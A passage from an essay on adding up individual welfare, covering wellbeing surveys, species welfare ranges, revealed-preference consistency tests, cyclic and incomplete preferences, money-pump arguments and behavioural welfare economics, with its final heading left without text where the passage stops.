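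Most research uses simpler measures. Some studies prompt people at random moments to rate how they feel, which comes closest to Edgeworth's hedonimeter. Others ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. This is cheaper, but it measures a judgement about one's life, which can differ from the sum of its moments, just as the memory of the cold water differed from the pain. Researchers also record smiles, heart rate and brain activity. These signs tend to match what people report, but researchers had to rely on reports to learn that they indicate happiness.

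The Happier Lives Institute compares charities by their effect on wellbeing. Its pilot study, *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, distinguishes three assumptions behind the use of wellbeing ratings. Comparability means that people who give the same number are equally well off. Linearity means that going from 2 to 3 is as large a gain as going from 7 to 8. Neutrality concerns where on the scale a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If someone rates her life at 4 and a charity extends it by ten years, the charity does 20 points of good if the neutral point is 2, but 10 points of harm if it is 5.

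There is good evidence that people use scales differently. Of Ng's students, 26 described themselves as "not too happy" or "not happy", yet 11 of them estimated that they had had more happiness than unhappiness over the year. In 2023 the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues reported a more direct test, in which they asked over 3,000 people additional questions that everyone should answer the same way. They found substantial differences in how people used the scale. These differences were related to demographic characteristics, and correcting for the differences in scale use changed some of the usual findings about wellbeing.

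The ratings are still informative. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in 2022 that the lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave, and the relationship was nearly linear. If differences in how people use the scale are random, they largely cancel out in the average of a big group. Differences between countries remain, though. The exam pass mark is 50 out of 100 in many Western countries but 60 in China, so a 5 out of 10 may sound neutral in those Western countries and like a failure in China.

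A more basic problem is that the top of the scale can mean different things to different people. If 10 stands for the best life a person can imagine, people with vivid imaginations will rate the same life lower. Hausman found the same distortion in the zero-one rule.

### Comparing species

Animals can't fill in questionnaires, but an experience-based sum has to include them. Edgeworth already had a formula for this in 1877, as Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, explains. The pleasure of a being s is

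πₛ = kₛ(f(yₛ) − f(βₛ))

Here yₛ is the amount of stimulus the being receives, βₛ is the lowest amount that gives it any pleasure, and kₛ is its capacity for pleasure. The function f rises more and more slowly. Edgeworth thought capacity rises with a being's place in the "order of evolution", so he did not intend Mr. Pongo, a gorilla famous at the time, to "count for one".

Beings with a greater capacity for happiness don't always produce more of it from the same resources. Edgeworth wrote that a hundred philosophers would produce more happiness than a hundred capuchin monkeys, but that the food for a hundred monkeys might not feed twenty philosophers. With that food, the philosophers would produce more happiness only if each were more than five times as happy as a monkey.

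He applied the same reasoning to people. He ranked social classes by capacity, treated being male as a ground for privilege, and concluded that education should go mainly to the "most advanced". He conceded that one could judge capacity only roughly, and that some of his conclusions depended on supposed differences. Baccini argues that the comparison with gorillas made giving humans different weights look like a natural extension of science. These rankings show how easily prejudice can supply the values of k when nobody can measure them, though they don't prove that all beings have equal capacities.

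Noticeable differences don't provide a good measure of k across species either. Dogs distinguish far more smells than people do, but it doesn't follow that they get more pleasure from smelling. Edgeworth's unit of time causes a similar problem. Some flies can see a light flicker at about four times the highest rate humans can. If flies feel anything at all, and if this rate reflects the shortest experience they can have, a second of pleasure would contain about four times as many units for a fly as for a person.

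The research organisation Rethink Priorities published the best-known modern estimates of species' welfare ranges in 2023. A species' welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst that a typical member can feel, expressed here as a fraction of the human range. The researchers listed dozens of traits that might indicate a capacity for strong feelings, such as play and anxiety-like behaviour, and judged how likely each species was to have them. They combined these judgements in several models and lowered the results to allow for the chance that a species feels nothing.

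For chickens, the middle estimate was about 0.33, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.87. For shrimp, it was about 0.03, with an interval from 0 to slightly more than the human value. The spread comes largely from disagreement about what indicates intensity. A chicken has roughly 1/400 as many neurons as a person, so a model based only on neuron count puts the chicken's range near the bottom of its interval, while a model that gives every sentient animal the same range puts it near 1. All the estimates assume that welfare consists of pleasure and pain, and most assume that a species with more of the listed traits feels more intensely.

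More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any one time. Together they would count for about as much as 40 million people at the low estimate and about 17 billion at the high estimate, over twice the number of humans. These figures describe what chickens could feel, so someone still has to estimate how good or bad their lives are. But the choice of model alone can determine whether a sum over all conscious beings depends mostly on humans or on chickens.

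### Whether feelings fit on one scale

So far we have assumed that each experience has one number. In the essay *A Simple Two-Axis Model of Subjective States*, the blogger moridinamael denies this on the grounds that joy and suffering don't simply cancel. Suppose Ann has a headache while an old friend is briefly in town. Talking to the friend makes her happy, and her head still hurts. We could describe her options with two numbers each:

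| | Joy | Suffering | Total if suffering counts fully | Total if it counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the friend with a headache | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Resting alone without a headache | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Resting alone with a headache | 1 | 4 | −3 | −1 |

Resting without a headache is better than seeing the friend if a unit of suffering cancels more than 0.8 units of joy, and worse if it cancels less. This is the same problem as Bob's weight, but within one person. One of Ng's students similarly objected that happiness and suffering are separate things that can't be summed, although 27 of the 41 students said his definition of net happiness matched their own exactly.

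A commenter on the essay replied that utility is for choosing the best outcome, and a two-dimensional model can't do that. Another answered that whether people have a single ranking is an empirical question, and that needing one doesn't show that they do. The second commenter is right. We could use Ann's own choices to decide how much joy offsets a given amount of suffering, but then the sum would again depend on her preferences, including any cycles and gaps in them.

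As with utility sets, the planner could instead accept only the rankings that hold at every plausible exchange rate. Resting without a headache ranks above resting with one at every rate, because it has more joy and less suffering. The rankings of the other pairs depend on the rate.

Even a single kind of feeling may lack an exact intensity. If someone removes the sugar from Ann's coffee one grain at a time, she can't taste any single change, but she can easily tell the first cup from the last. If her pleasure stayed the same whenever she noticed no change, she would enjoy the first and last cups equally, and she doesn't. So either her pleasure can change without her noticing, or it has no precise amount.

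This matters when many people each lose something too small to notice. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine taking one cent from everybody and giving it all to one person. If unnoticed losses count for nothing, this is an improvement, and so is each repetition, until everyone else is poor. A sum can avoid that result by counting fractions of a noticeable step, but then it includes differences that nobody notices.

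### Choosing a worse experience

Ng also asked the students about their aims in life. Nineteen said they aimed to maximise their own happiness. Another 19 said they would help others even if it left them less happy overall, after counting the pleasure of helping. The remaining three said neither their own happiness nor anyone else's was their main objective.

The 19 altruists are not a problem for a planner who adds up everyone's happiness, because what they give up goes to other people. Ng (2017) argues that every other apparent exception comes from effects on future happiness, effects on the happiness of others, or imperfect rationality. The last explanation is too convenient. It fits the cold-water experiment, where people misremembered how much pain they had felt, but not the choice of someone who knows exactly what she is giving up.

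The usual example is Nozick's experience machine from 1974, which would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many say they would refuse to plug in, even for a happier life, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them. Part of their reluctance may be attachment to the life they know. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and about half chose to stay. But nothing in the story suggests that those who chose to leave had misjudged how the machine would feel.

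A planner who adds up experiences should plug everyone into the machine if that raises total happiness, even if everyone understands the machine and refuses it. That violates the Pareto principle, which Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities depends on. The planner therefore can't use that argument as it stands, and has to rely on Edgeworth's unproven first principle or on an axiom like Ng's, restated in terms of how people feel.

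## How far individual choices depart from coherence

A planner who adds up experiences doesn't need people to have coherent preferences, but Harsanyi's planner does. A planner who uses utility sets can handle gaps in people's preferences but not cycles. So how workable each approach looks depends partly on how incoherent people actually are. Hausman doubted that many people have preferences orderly enough to compare. A more optimistic view is that people have coherent preferences but choose with some noise.

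### Putting a price on inconsistency

Economists often test coherence by watching what a person buys at different prices. If Ann buys one basket of fruit when she could have afforded another, they infer that she likes hers at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, they infer that she strictly prefers hers, because she could have had the other one and more fruit besides. Suppose she spends $20 on each of two days:

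| | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Ann buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $2 | $1 | 8 apples, 4 bananas | $16 |
| Day 2 | $1 | $2 | 4 apples, 8 bananas | $16 |

On each day, Ann could have bought the other day's basket and had $4 left for more fruit. If she prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits both purchases.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions across any number of purchases. If Ann buys basket x when she could afford y, and buys y when she could afford z, she violates GARP by buying z when x costs less than she spends. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function, increasing in every good, fits all of them. That function only ranks baskets, but Harsanyi's sum requires utilities whose differences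 are also meaningful, so expected utility requires a stricter test.

Nearly everyone who makes enough choices violates GARP somewhere, so Afriat also proposed a measure of how severe the violations are. His critical cost-efficiency index is the largest fraction e at which the contradictions disappear if we count a basket as turned down only when it cost at most e times the budget. Ann scores 0.80, because each basket she turned down cost $16 out of her $20 budget. If she had bought 6 apples and 7 bananas on day 2, a basket that would have cost $19 on day 1, she would score 0.95, because dropping the day 1 comparison is enough to remove the contradiction. That score means she wastes up to 5% of her budget by choosing inconsistently.

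The worst contradiction sets the score, so one careless purchase can lower it. But someone who makes a few choices from budgets that barely overlap will score close to 1 almost whatever she chooses.

### Fifty choices from each person

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, ran this test on 154 people who had each made 50 choices. In each round, a subject bought tokens in three accounts, only one of which would pay out. Token prices changed from round to round. One account had a known one-in-three chance of paying, and the other two split the remaining two-thirds chance in a proportion unknown to the subjects.

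Twenty of the 154 people were perfectly consistent with maximising some utility function, but nobody was perfectly consistent with maximising expected utility. Still, 28.6% scored above 0.9 for expected utility, which means their choices fit that theory if we disregard less than a tenth of each budget. Just over half scored above 0.85.

To see how much the unknown odds contributed to this, they compared the results with those of an otherwise identical experiment in *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025). In that experiment, 168 other people knew that each account had a one-in-three chance.

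| | Unknown odds | Known odds |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 154 | 168 |
| Perfectly consistent with some utility function | 20 (13.0%) | 27 (16.1%) |
| Perfectly consistent with expected utility | 0 | 0 |
| Share of budget to disregard for GARP, median subject | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| The same, for the subject at the 90th percentile | 13.6% | 17.2% |
| Score above 0.95 for expected utility | 14.3% | 16.1% |

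The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in basic consistency or in consistency with expected utility. On a $20 budget, the median subject in each group wasted up to about 70 cents through inconsistent choices.

Expected utility fits much less well. With known odds, the median score is 0.968 for consistency with some utility function and 0.874 for consistency with expected utility, which raises the waste from 64 cents to about $2.50. Most of the drop comes from purchases that hardly any theory of choice permits. Suppose a token costs 1 in account X and 2 in account Y, and a subject buys 10 in X and 20 in Y, for a total of 50. Since the accounts are equally likely to pay, 20 in X and 10 in Y would have given her the same prospects for 40. Her purchase doesn't violate GARP, because she might prefer account Y. Requiring subjects to care only about payoffs and their probabilities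 lowers the median score to 0.898. Adding independence, the axiom that Allais's choices violate, lowers it only a little more, to 0.874.

Theories like Buchak's, which relax independence and keep the other requirements, can't explain most of what these subjects did. For 65 of the 168, dropping independence didn't improve the fit at all.

When the odds are unknown, more of the departure looks deliberate. A cautious person might buy more in the account with known odds than in the cheaper of the other two, even when the known account costs more, and do so whichever of the other two is cheaper. No single estimate of the odds justifies this, because it would have to put both unknown accounts below one third when together they have two thirds. Some subjects bought nearly equal amounts in the two unknown accounts, so that their winnings wouldn't depend on which of those accounts paid. One of them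 scored 0.943 for having some utility function but only 0.660 for expected utility. A model with one extra parameter raised this to 0.852. It values a purchase at

⅔·α·u(worse) + ⅓·u(known) + ⅔·(1 − α)·u(better)

where "worse" and "better" are the lower and the higher payoff in the two accounts with unknown odds. Setting α at ½ gives expected utility with equal odds, and a higher α means more caution. For most subjects the best-fitting α was close to ½, and typically a little above it. The model still contains a utility function u, so over sure outcomes this subject could enter a sum as easily as one of Buchak's agents.

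If we allow for caution or boldness about unknown odds in general, 68.2% of subjects score above 0.9. A looser theory always fits better, so Dembo and colleagues checked whether noise could account for the improvement. They simulated subjects who chose at random but whose scores for treating all three accounts as equally likely matched those of the real subjects. The looser theory improved the fit more for real subjects than for simulated ones, which is hard to explain by random mistakes alone.

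The subjects with known odds were undergraduates in California. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, got essentially the same results from students and from a general sample of Americans. Most people's choices were consistent with some utility function, and they responded to prices in the direction that expected utility predicts, but not by the predicted amount. Most of these subjects passed a test that most of Dembo's failed, perhaps only because they had fewer chances to contradict themselves.

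It is also easy to be consistent about money, because everyone knows more is better and the tokens differ only in price and odds. Someone who divides tokens almost perfectly could still have no idea how to weigh teaching two more people to read against extending two people's lives.

### Cycles or changes of mind

Ann contradicted herself directly with two baskets. With three or more goods, someone can also violate GARP through a longer loop even though no two of their purchases conflict. Purchases like that would be good evidence of a complete but cyclic preference. But in both of Dembo's experiments, everyone who violated GARP had also contradicted themselves directly at least once, which rules out a complete preference, even a cyclic one.

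Dembo and colleagues read the direct contradictions as a sign of incomplete preferences. They may be right, since a person who can't rank two baskets could pick either one on different days. But a slip of the mouse or a change of mind between rounds would produce the same contradiction, so these data don't show which of the three caused it.

The best-known evidence for cycles comes from an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell, from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. Neighbouring gambles have such similar odds that people may choose the bigger prize. The first and last gambles have clearly different odds, so people may choose the better chance, making their preferences cyclic. Tversky picked eight students who seemed prone to this and showed them each of the ten pairs 20 times. He counted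 a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time, and by that count most of the eight had cycles.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object to inferring a cycle from how often a person picks each option. Suppose the car buyer ranks the cars A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. She then picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, just as two of the three utility functions did under majority rule. Tversky would have said that she has a cycle, although her ranking is transitive on every day.

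They propose a different test. If a person has a transitive ranking every time she chooses, though perhaps not the same ranking, then for any three options

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The car buyer just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time would pass Tversky's test but fail this one, with 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. She must have ranked A above B and B above C on at least 80% of occasions, so she should have picked A over C at least that often. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations no more often than the roughly 5% rate that a statistical test produces by chance.

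Early replications supported Tversky, as Ranyard and Taylor recount in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, but most later ones haven't. *Risky Decision Making* lists several recent attempts that failed to reproduce his pattern, including Birnbaum and Gutierrez's *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007).

But passing the test doesn't prove that a person's preferences contain no cycle. The car buyer's percentages would look the same if her preferences were cyclic and she chose with a lot of noise. The result is also less useful to a planner than it seems. Someone with three rankings has three utility functions, and her choices don't fix a common unit for them, just as Ulysses's choices don't fix one for his.

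Asking people the same questions twice distinguishes mistakes from cyclic preferences better than asking once. Suppose Ann prefers A to B to C but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If we ask her once about each pair, her answers will form a cycle 9% of the time. They will form the same cycle in two separate rounds less than 1% of the time. So if 9% of people give cyclic answers, this is not evidence against coherence unless the same people keep repeating the same cycles.

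Another method uses response times. People tend to decide faster when they like one option much more than the other. If the car buyer picks A over B 60% of the time, she may still mildly prefer B, because lopsided noise could make her choose A more often than not. Her choices are much better evidence that she prefers A if she is also faster when she picks A. Fehr and co-authors had worked out how response times can reveal a preference when choices are noisy, and Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) apply the idea to cycles in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*. In two datasets, they found that a substantial proportion of the transitivity violations were genuine, and that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could account for them.

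This is the strongest evidence that some people really do have cyclic preferences. But it concerns only the share of violations that are genuine, and if violations are rare, genuine cycles are even rarer.

### Letting people decline to choose

When an experimenter makes someone choose between options she hasn't ranked, her choice looks like a preference. A few experiments have let people decline to choose. In one, reported by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti in 2022, subjects could leave pairs of gambles unranked. The researchers estimated each subject's preferences from her answers and paid her according to the estimate, which gave her a reason to answer honestly. About 40% of the subjects left at least one pair unranked, though they did so infrequently. Inconsistencies and reversals were more common when subjects had to choose, so some of the apparent noise in other experiments may come from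 forcing people to choose between options they haven't ranked.

Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues found something similar with real goods. Some of their subjects had to choose, while others could pay a small fee to put the choice off. Choices that people made freely were generally more consistent than choices they had to make.

A 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva is harder to explain as simple carelessness. They asked some questions three times in a row and told subjects about the repetition beforehand. Most subjects still changed their answer to at least one of these questions, and some paid a small amount to have a coin decide for them. A person who clearly preferred one option and only chose the other by mistake wouldn't pay for a coin toss. These people may have had no preference between the options, or they may have liked to spread their bets.

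People have gaps in their preferences even between simple gambles, but they report few of them when given the option. A planner who uses utility sets can tolerate these gaps if they are narrow. The experiments mostly count the gaps and don't measure their width, which determines how many outcomes the planner can rank.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic discovered are difficult to put down to noise, because they run mostly in one direction. A typical pair of bets looks like this:

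| | Win | Lose | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | $4 with chance 35/36 | $1 with chance 1/36 | $3.86 |
| Riskier bet | $16 with chance 11/36 | $1.50 with chance 25/36 | $3.85 |

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Their experiments used real money and careful controls, and confirmed it. When subjects who played for money chose the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher about 70% of the time. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only about 13% of the time. If these reversals were random errors, the two rates should have been much closer.

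Reversals usually come from overpricing the riskier bet, even though they look like cycles. Suppose Ann chooses the safer of two bets, but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5. We can then offer her a choice between each bet and a sure $4. If she takes the riskier bet over $4, and $4 over the safer bet, her preferences form a cycle. If she takes $4 over both bets, she priced the riskier one too high. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used this method in 1990 and found that only about a tenth of reversals were cycles, while around two thirds came from overpricing the riskier bet alone.

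Most people who show preference reversals rank options one way when they choose and another way when they name prices, and each ranking may be transitive. Bruhin (2022) shows that the disagreement between the two rankings is fairly predictable. A model that sorts people into types could predict how the types would differ in how often they reverse their preferences, even in a choice context other than the one used to fit it.

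How much money Ann loses depends on whether someone exploits her inconsistent preferences. Picking the wrong bet costs her about a cent on average. But a trader could sell her the riskier bet for $5, let her swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3.50, making $1.50.

### Noise and the Allais pattern

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains, losses and probabilities. They based it on a set of choices that violate expected utility, including versions of Allais's. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues posed these choices again to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results replicated for 94% of the questions, though the effects were often somewhat weaker.

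Replicating the pattern doesn't establish its cause, and noise in people's choices can produce the same pattern. Suppose someone with coherent preferences mildly prefers a sure prize to a gamble, and picks it 80% of the time. If the chance of winning is halved in both options, then by independence she still prefers the safer one, but half as strongly. The same amount of noise now reverses her choice more often, so she might pick the safer option only 66% of the time. Across the two questions, she would switch from safe to risky 27% of the time and from risky to safe 13% of the time. Researchers take this imbalance as evidence against independence, even though her preferences satisfy it.

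Researchers can try to avoid the problem by asking people what each gamble is worth to them and comparing the averages, in the hope that errors cancel. However, *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) proves that this test can be biased even when people are equally likely to deviate from expected utility in either direction.

In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues use a method that works however noise affects choices. They find a systematic preference for the Allais pattern in new experimental data that noise can't explain. So people do violate independence, but the violations needn't be large. Researchers design these gambles to expose violations. Across 50 ordinary budgets with known odds, adding independence to the requirements for coherence increased the median subject's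 measured departure by only about 2.4% of the budget. Experience may reduce violations further. In *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, John List and Haigh found the Allais pattern less often in Chicago futures traders than in students.

### Now and later

Ulysses's problem has a milder everyday form, which economists call present bias. They often model it by multiplying the value of everything that isn't immediate by a number β. If β is 0.9 and we ignore ordinary impatience, a person is indifferent between $9 today and $10 next week. If she is offered $9 in four weeks or $10 in five, she prefers the $10. Four weeks later, she would rather take $9.50 immediately than wait another week for the $10.

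Present bias is small for money. A 2021 review by Taisuke Imai and colleagues covered 220 estimates from one widely used type of experiment and found an average β of around 0.95 to 0.97, with some evidence that researchers over-report present bias. But money is a poor test, because people don't usually consume it as soon as they receive it. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger therefore had people divide tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and then again when the earlier date arrived. The second time, people assigned roughly a tenth less work to the earlier date than they had planned. The estimated β was about 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money.

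Unlike most of the departures measured with budgets, this one has a direction, so averaging over many choices won't remove it.

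## Whether incoherence is an error that can be corrected

If Ann's hand slips and she clicks on the wrong basket of fruit, a planner can ignore the click, because she would take it back herself. Cycles, gaps and present bias may be mistakes of the same kind. If so, the planner could correct everyone's preferences first and then add up the corrected utility functions. The sum would still need a common unit, but each person would have a single function to convert into it. This works only if incoherent preferences are mistakes and there is one right way to correct them.

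### Exploiting a cycle

To argue that cyclic preferences are mistaken, philosophers usually show how someone could exploit them. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a story from the 1950s about a dean and a new professor with a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The professor would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more. He would rather still be an associate professor at $5,500, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has his original contract back and has lost $60, and the dean can start again.

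The professor could escape by thinking ahead. He knows that if he held the associate contract, he would pay to get the full professorship back. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave him with the full professorship and less money, which he likes less than being an assistant professor. So he stops after the first swap, in a job he prefers to the one he started with.

Gustafsson has another version that works on people who think ahead. Suppose the car buyer, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, already owns car A. A dealer tells her in advance that he will make up to three offers, and that he will leave as soon as she accepts one:

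1. She pays him $20 and keeps A.
2. She swaps A for B.
3. She swaps A for C.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, so she would take B. The first is in effect a choice between B and paying $20 to keep A. If having A instead of B is worth more than $20 to her, she pays. She could have kept both the car and the $20 by refusing all three offers, and she knew that from the start. A longer series of offers could cost her over a million dollars, provided that her preferences stay the same as she gets poorer.

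She could try to protect herself by resolving to refuse every offer. But the third offer is for a car she prefers, and Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's own preference. She could also say that she hates being exploited, so keeping A for $20 is worse than it looks. He replies that she already knows she won't keep A for free, so she should disregard that opportunity as she would a sunk cost.

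Few people ever meet such a dealer, but Gustafsson's argument doesn't require them to. He holds that preferences are irrational if there is a possible situation in which they would lead someone to pay knowingly for what she could have kept for free. A planner who cares about how the buyer's life goes may wonder why a loss to an imaginary dealer should count against preferences that serve the buyer well enough in daily life.

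The money-pump argument also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) points out that it applies only to cycles of strict preference, and not to the coffee drinker whose indifference between similar amounts of sugar isn't transitive. Gustafsson had extended it to such cases in 2010 by replacing the options with lotteries. But in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), he argued that the money pump for transitivity fails if it is rational to have gaps in one's preferences, as when someone can't rank a career in law against one as a clarinettist. His arguments for independence and continuity in the 2022 book also assume that preferences have no such gaps. Much of the case against incoherence therefore depends on whether these gaps are mistakes.

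### Exploiting a gap

Suppose Ann can't rank a Fabergé egg against her wedding album, and still can't when a dollar is added to the egg. She has the egg and the dollar. A trader offers her the album for both, and since she doesn't prefer what she has, she may accept. He then offers her the egg without the dollar in exchange for the album, and she may accept that too. She now has the egg again but has lost the dollar. If she had been indifferent between the egg and the album, she would have refused the first trade, because the egg with a dollar would have been better than the album.

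In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley uses the egg and the album to illustrate gaps in preferences. He was criticising the claim, common in discussions of AI safety, that theorems show any agent can be exploited unless it maximises expected utility. He points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation, and that money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rely on assumptions that could be false.

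Ann's preferences allow her to make both trades but don't force her to. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she had given up the egg with the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

If she knows all the offers in advance, thinks ahead and has transitive strict preferences, this policy never requires her to act against a preference. Suppose it did, by forbidding an option she preferred to everything it allowed. The forbidden option is worse than one she turned down earlier. Because her strict preferences are transitive, everything the policy allows is also worse than the option she turned down. She would have foreseen that only worse options lay ahead, so she wouldn't have turned it down.

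Gustafsson's own argument against gaps is more elaborate, because he wants the agent to have no choice but to pay. In one version, Ann has the egg and knows that she'll get up to four offers, which stop when she accepts one:

1. She pays $1 and keeps the egg.
2. She pays $2 and keeps the egg.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She pays $1 and swaps the egg for the album.

At the fourth offer, she might keep the egg or take the album and lose a dollar, since she can't rank the two. Taking the album at the third offer is therefore safer, because refusing could cost her a dollar and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album. At the second offer, she can't rank the album against paying $2 for the egg, so she might do either. Paying $1 at the first offer is safer than risking paying $2, so she pays, although she could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

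Thornley's policy protects her here too. After refusing the album for free, she won't pay $1 for it, so she would keep the egg at the fourth offer. After refusing to pay $1, she won't pay $2 either. Since she can expect to follow the policy later, she has no reason to pay at the start.

Gustafsson replied to Thornley that an option Ann could have chosen earlier shouldn't concern her once it is gone. When Ann holds the album and the trader offers her the egg, she can no longer have both the egg and the dollar. She can still have the album or the egg, and neither is better than the other, so in his view she has no reason to rule out the egg. His argument relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get.

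Ann doesn't need a reason to think that the album is better, though. Her preferences leave the choice open, so she has to settle it somehow, and she loses nothing by considering what she gave up. Gustafsson could answer that settling it another way would be just as rational and might lose her money. That may be true, but it only shows that people with gaps need a good rule for breaking ties. A tie-breaking rule wouldn't help the car buyer, because any policy that saves her $20 requires her to refuse a car she prefers. So the money pump is a much better argument against cycles than against gaps.

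Under Thornley's policy, Ann's choices depend on what she gave up first, so they don't give a planner one utility function for her. Once she has traded for the album, she acts as if she preferred it, and some critics say that the policy therefore fills the gap. But if she had started with the album and a dollar and traded both for the egg, the same policy would have made her keep the egg.

Gaps can also lead to odd preferences when no trader is involved. Suppose Ann would like one more apple and one more orange, but can't rank what she has now against gaining three apples and losing an orange, or against gaining three oranges and losing an apple. A coin toss between these two trades would give her, on average, one more of each fruit. If every function in her utility set assigns a fixed value to each apple and each orange, they all rank the toss above what she has, yet she doesn't prefer either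 result of the toss to what she has. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) introduces an axiom that rules this out by requiring anyone who prefers one lottery to another to prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that this axiom conflicts with independence when preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options. Someone who defends gaps therefore has to give up one of the two, though both look plausible.

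van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, study tests like adding a dollar to the egg and work out exactly when they reveal a gap. They conclude that such tests need not reveal a problem for rational choice.

### Ways to repair a cycle

Suppose the car buyer accepts that her cycle is a mistake. She can remove it by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each reversal leaves a different car ranked first. She could also decide that the cars are equally good. The money pump gives her a reason to make one of these changes, but no reason to choose one over the others.

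Knowing how strong a person's preferences are would help, but it wouldn't settle how to correct them. Suppose she prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 2 and C to A by 1. Reversing the weakest preference ranks A first, B second and C third. Another method uses least squares to find the utilities whose differences are closest to these three numbers. It puts A one unit above both B and C, which tie.

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank options without first deciding what someone really prefers. On their approach, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, regardless of what else is available or how the options are presented. Suppose the car buyer picks C from all three cars. She then never picks B when she could have A, or A when she could have C, so A is better than B and C is better than A. But she picks B when only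 B and C are available and C when all three are, so B and C stay unranked.

A ranking like this isn't transitive, but it can't contain a cycle. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, she couldn't choose any of them from a menu of all three, but she has to choose something.

This approach gives no ranking of surgery against no surgery for the patient whose decision depends on whether the doctor mentions the survival rate or the death rate. It also leaves some options unranked for people with present bias, who choose differently in advance and on the day. The more circumstances we include, the fewer pairs of options we can rank. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the planner discard some choices if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options. For example, when American visitors to London step in front of a car because they looked the wrong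 way, the planner does not have to treat this as a preference for being hit.

Discarding either of the patient's choices is harder to justify. Both descriptions are true, and each implies the other, so the planner would need a view about which one makes people judge better. Even with such a view, the planner would get only a ranking, which doesn't measure how much better one option is than another and so can't be used in a sum.

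### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists claim to know which choices to discard as mistakes. They ask what a person would choose with full information, unlimited attention, perfect reasoning and complete self-control, and treat those choices as the person's true preferences. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this the model of the inner rational agent and explained why removing mistakes might not make preferences coherent.

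A cafeteria customer might take cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Even if she reasoned perfectly, seeing the cake first might make her want it more, because being drawn to what she sees isn't an error of logic. The economists assume that she has a settled preference underlying these choices, but they don't identify any psychological process that would produce one.

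Staras (2019) makes a similar criticism of explanations in which a fast, automatic System 1 makes errors that a logical System 2 can correct. Economists have made very little effort to explain what System 2's reasoning consists of or how it would lead to preferences that satisfy the axioms.

If a person's preferences don't rank two options, the way the options are described may settle the choice without the person making a mistake. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, argue that the requirement to ignore differences in wording presupposes complete preferences, which rank every pair of options. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) points out that preferences change systematically with the way options are presented, which isn't explained by random fluctuation in the answers of people with complete preferences.

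These criticisms don't rule out correcting some mistakes. If someone reaches for a glass of petrol because she thinks it is gin, we know what she would do if she knew the facts, because she wants a drink throughout. It is harder to know this about the cafeteria customer, who doesn't want the same thing throughout.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the mistakes

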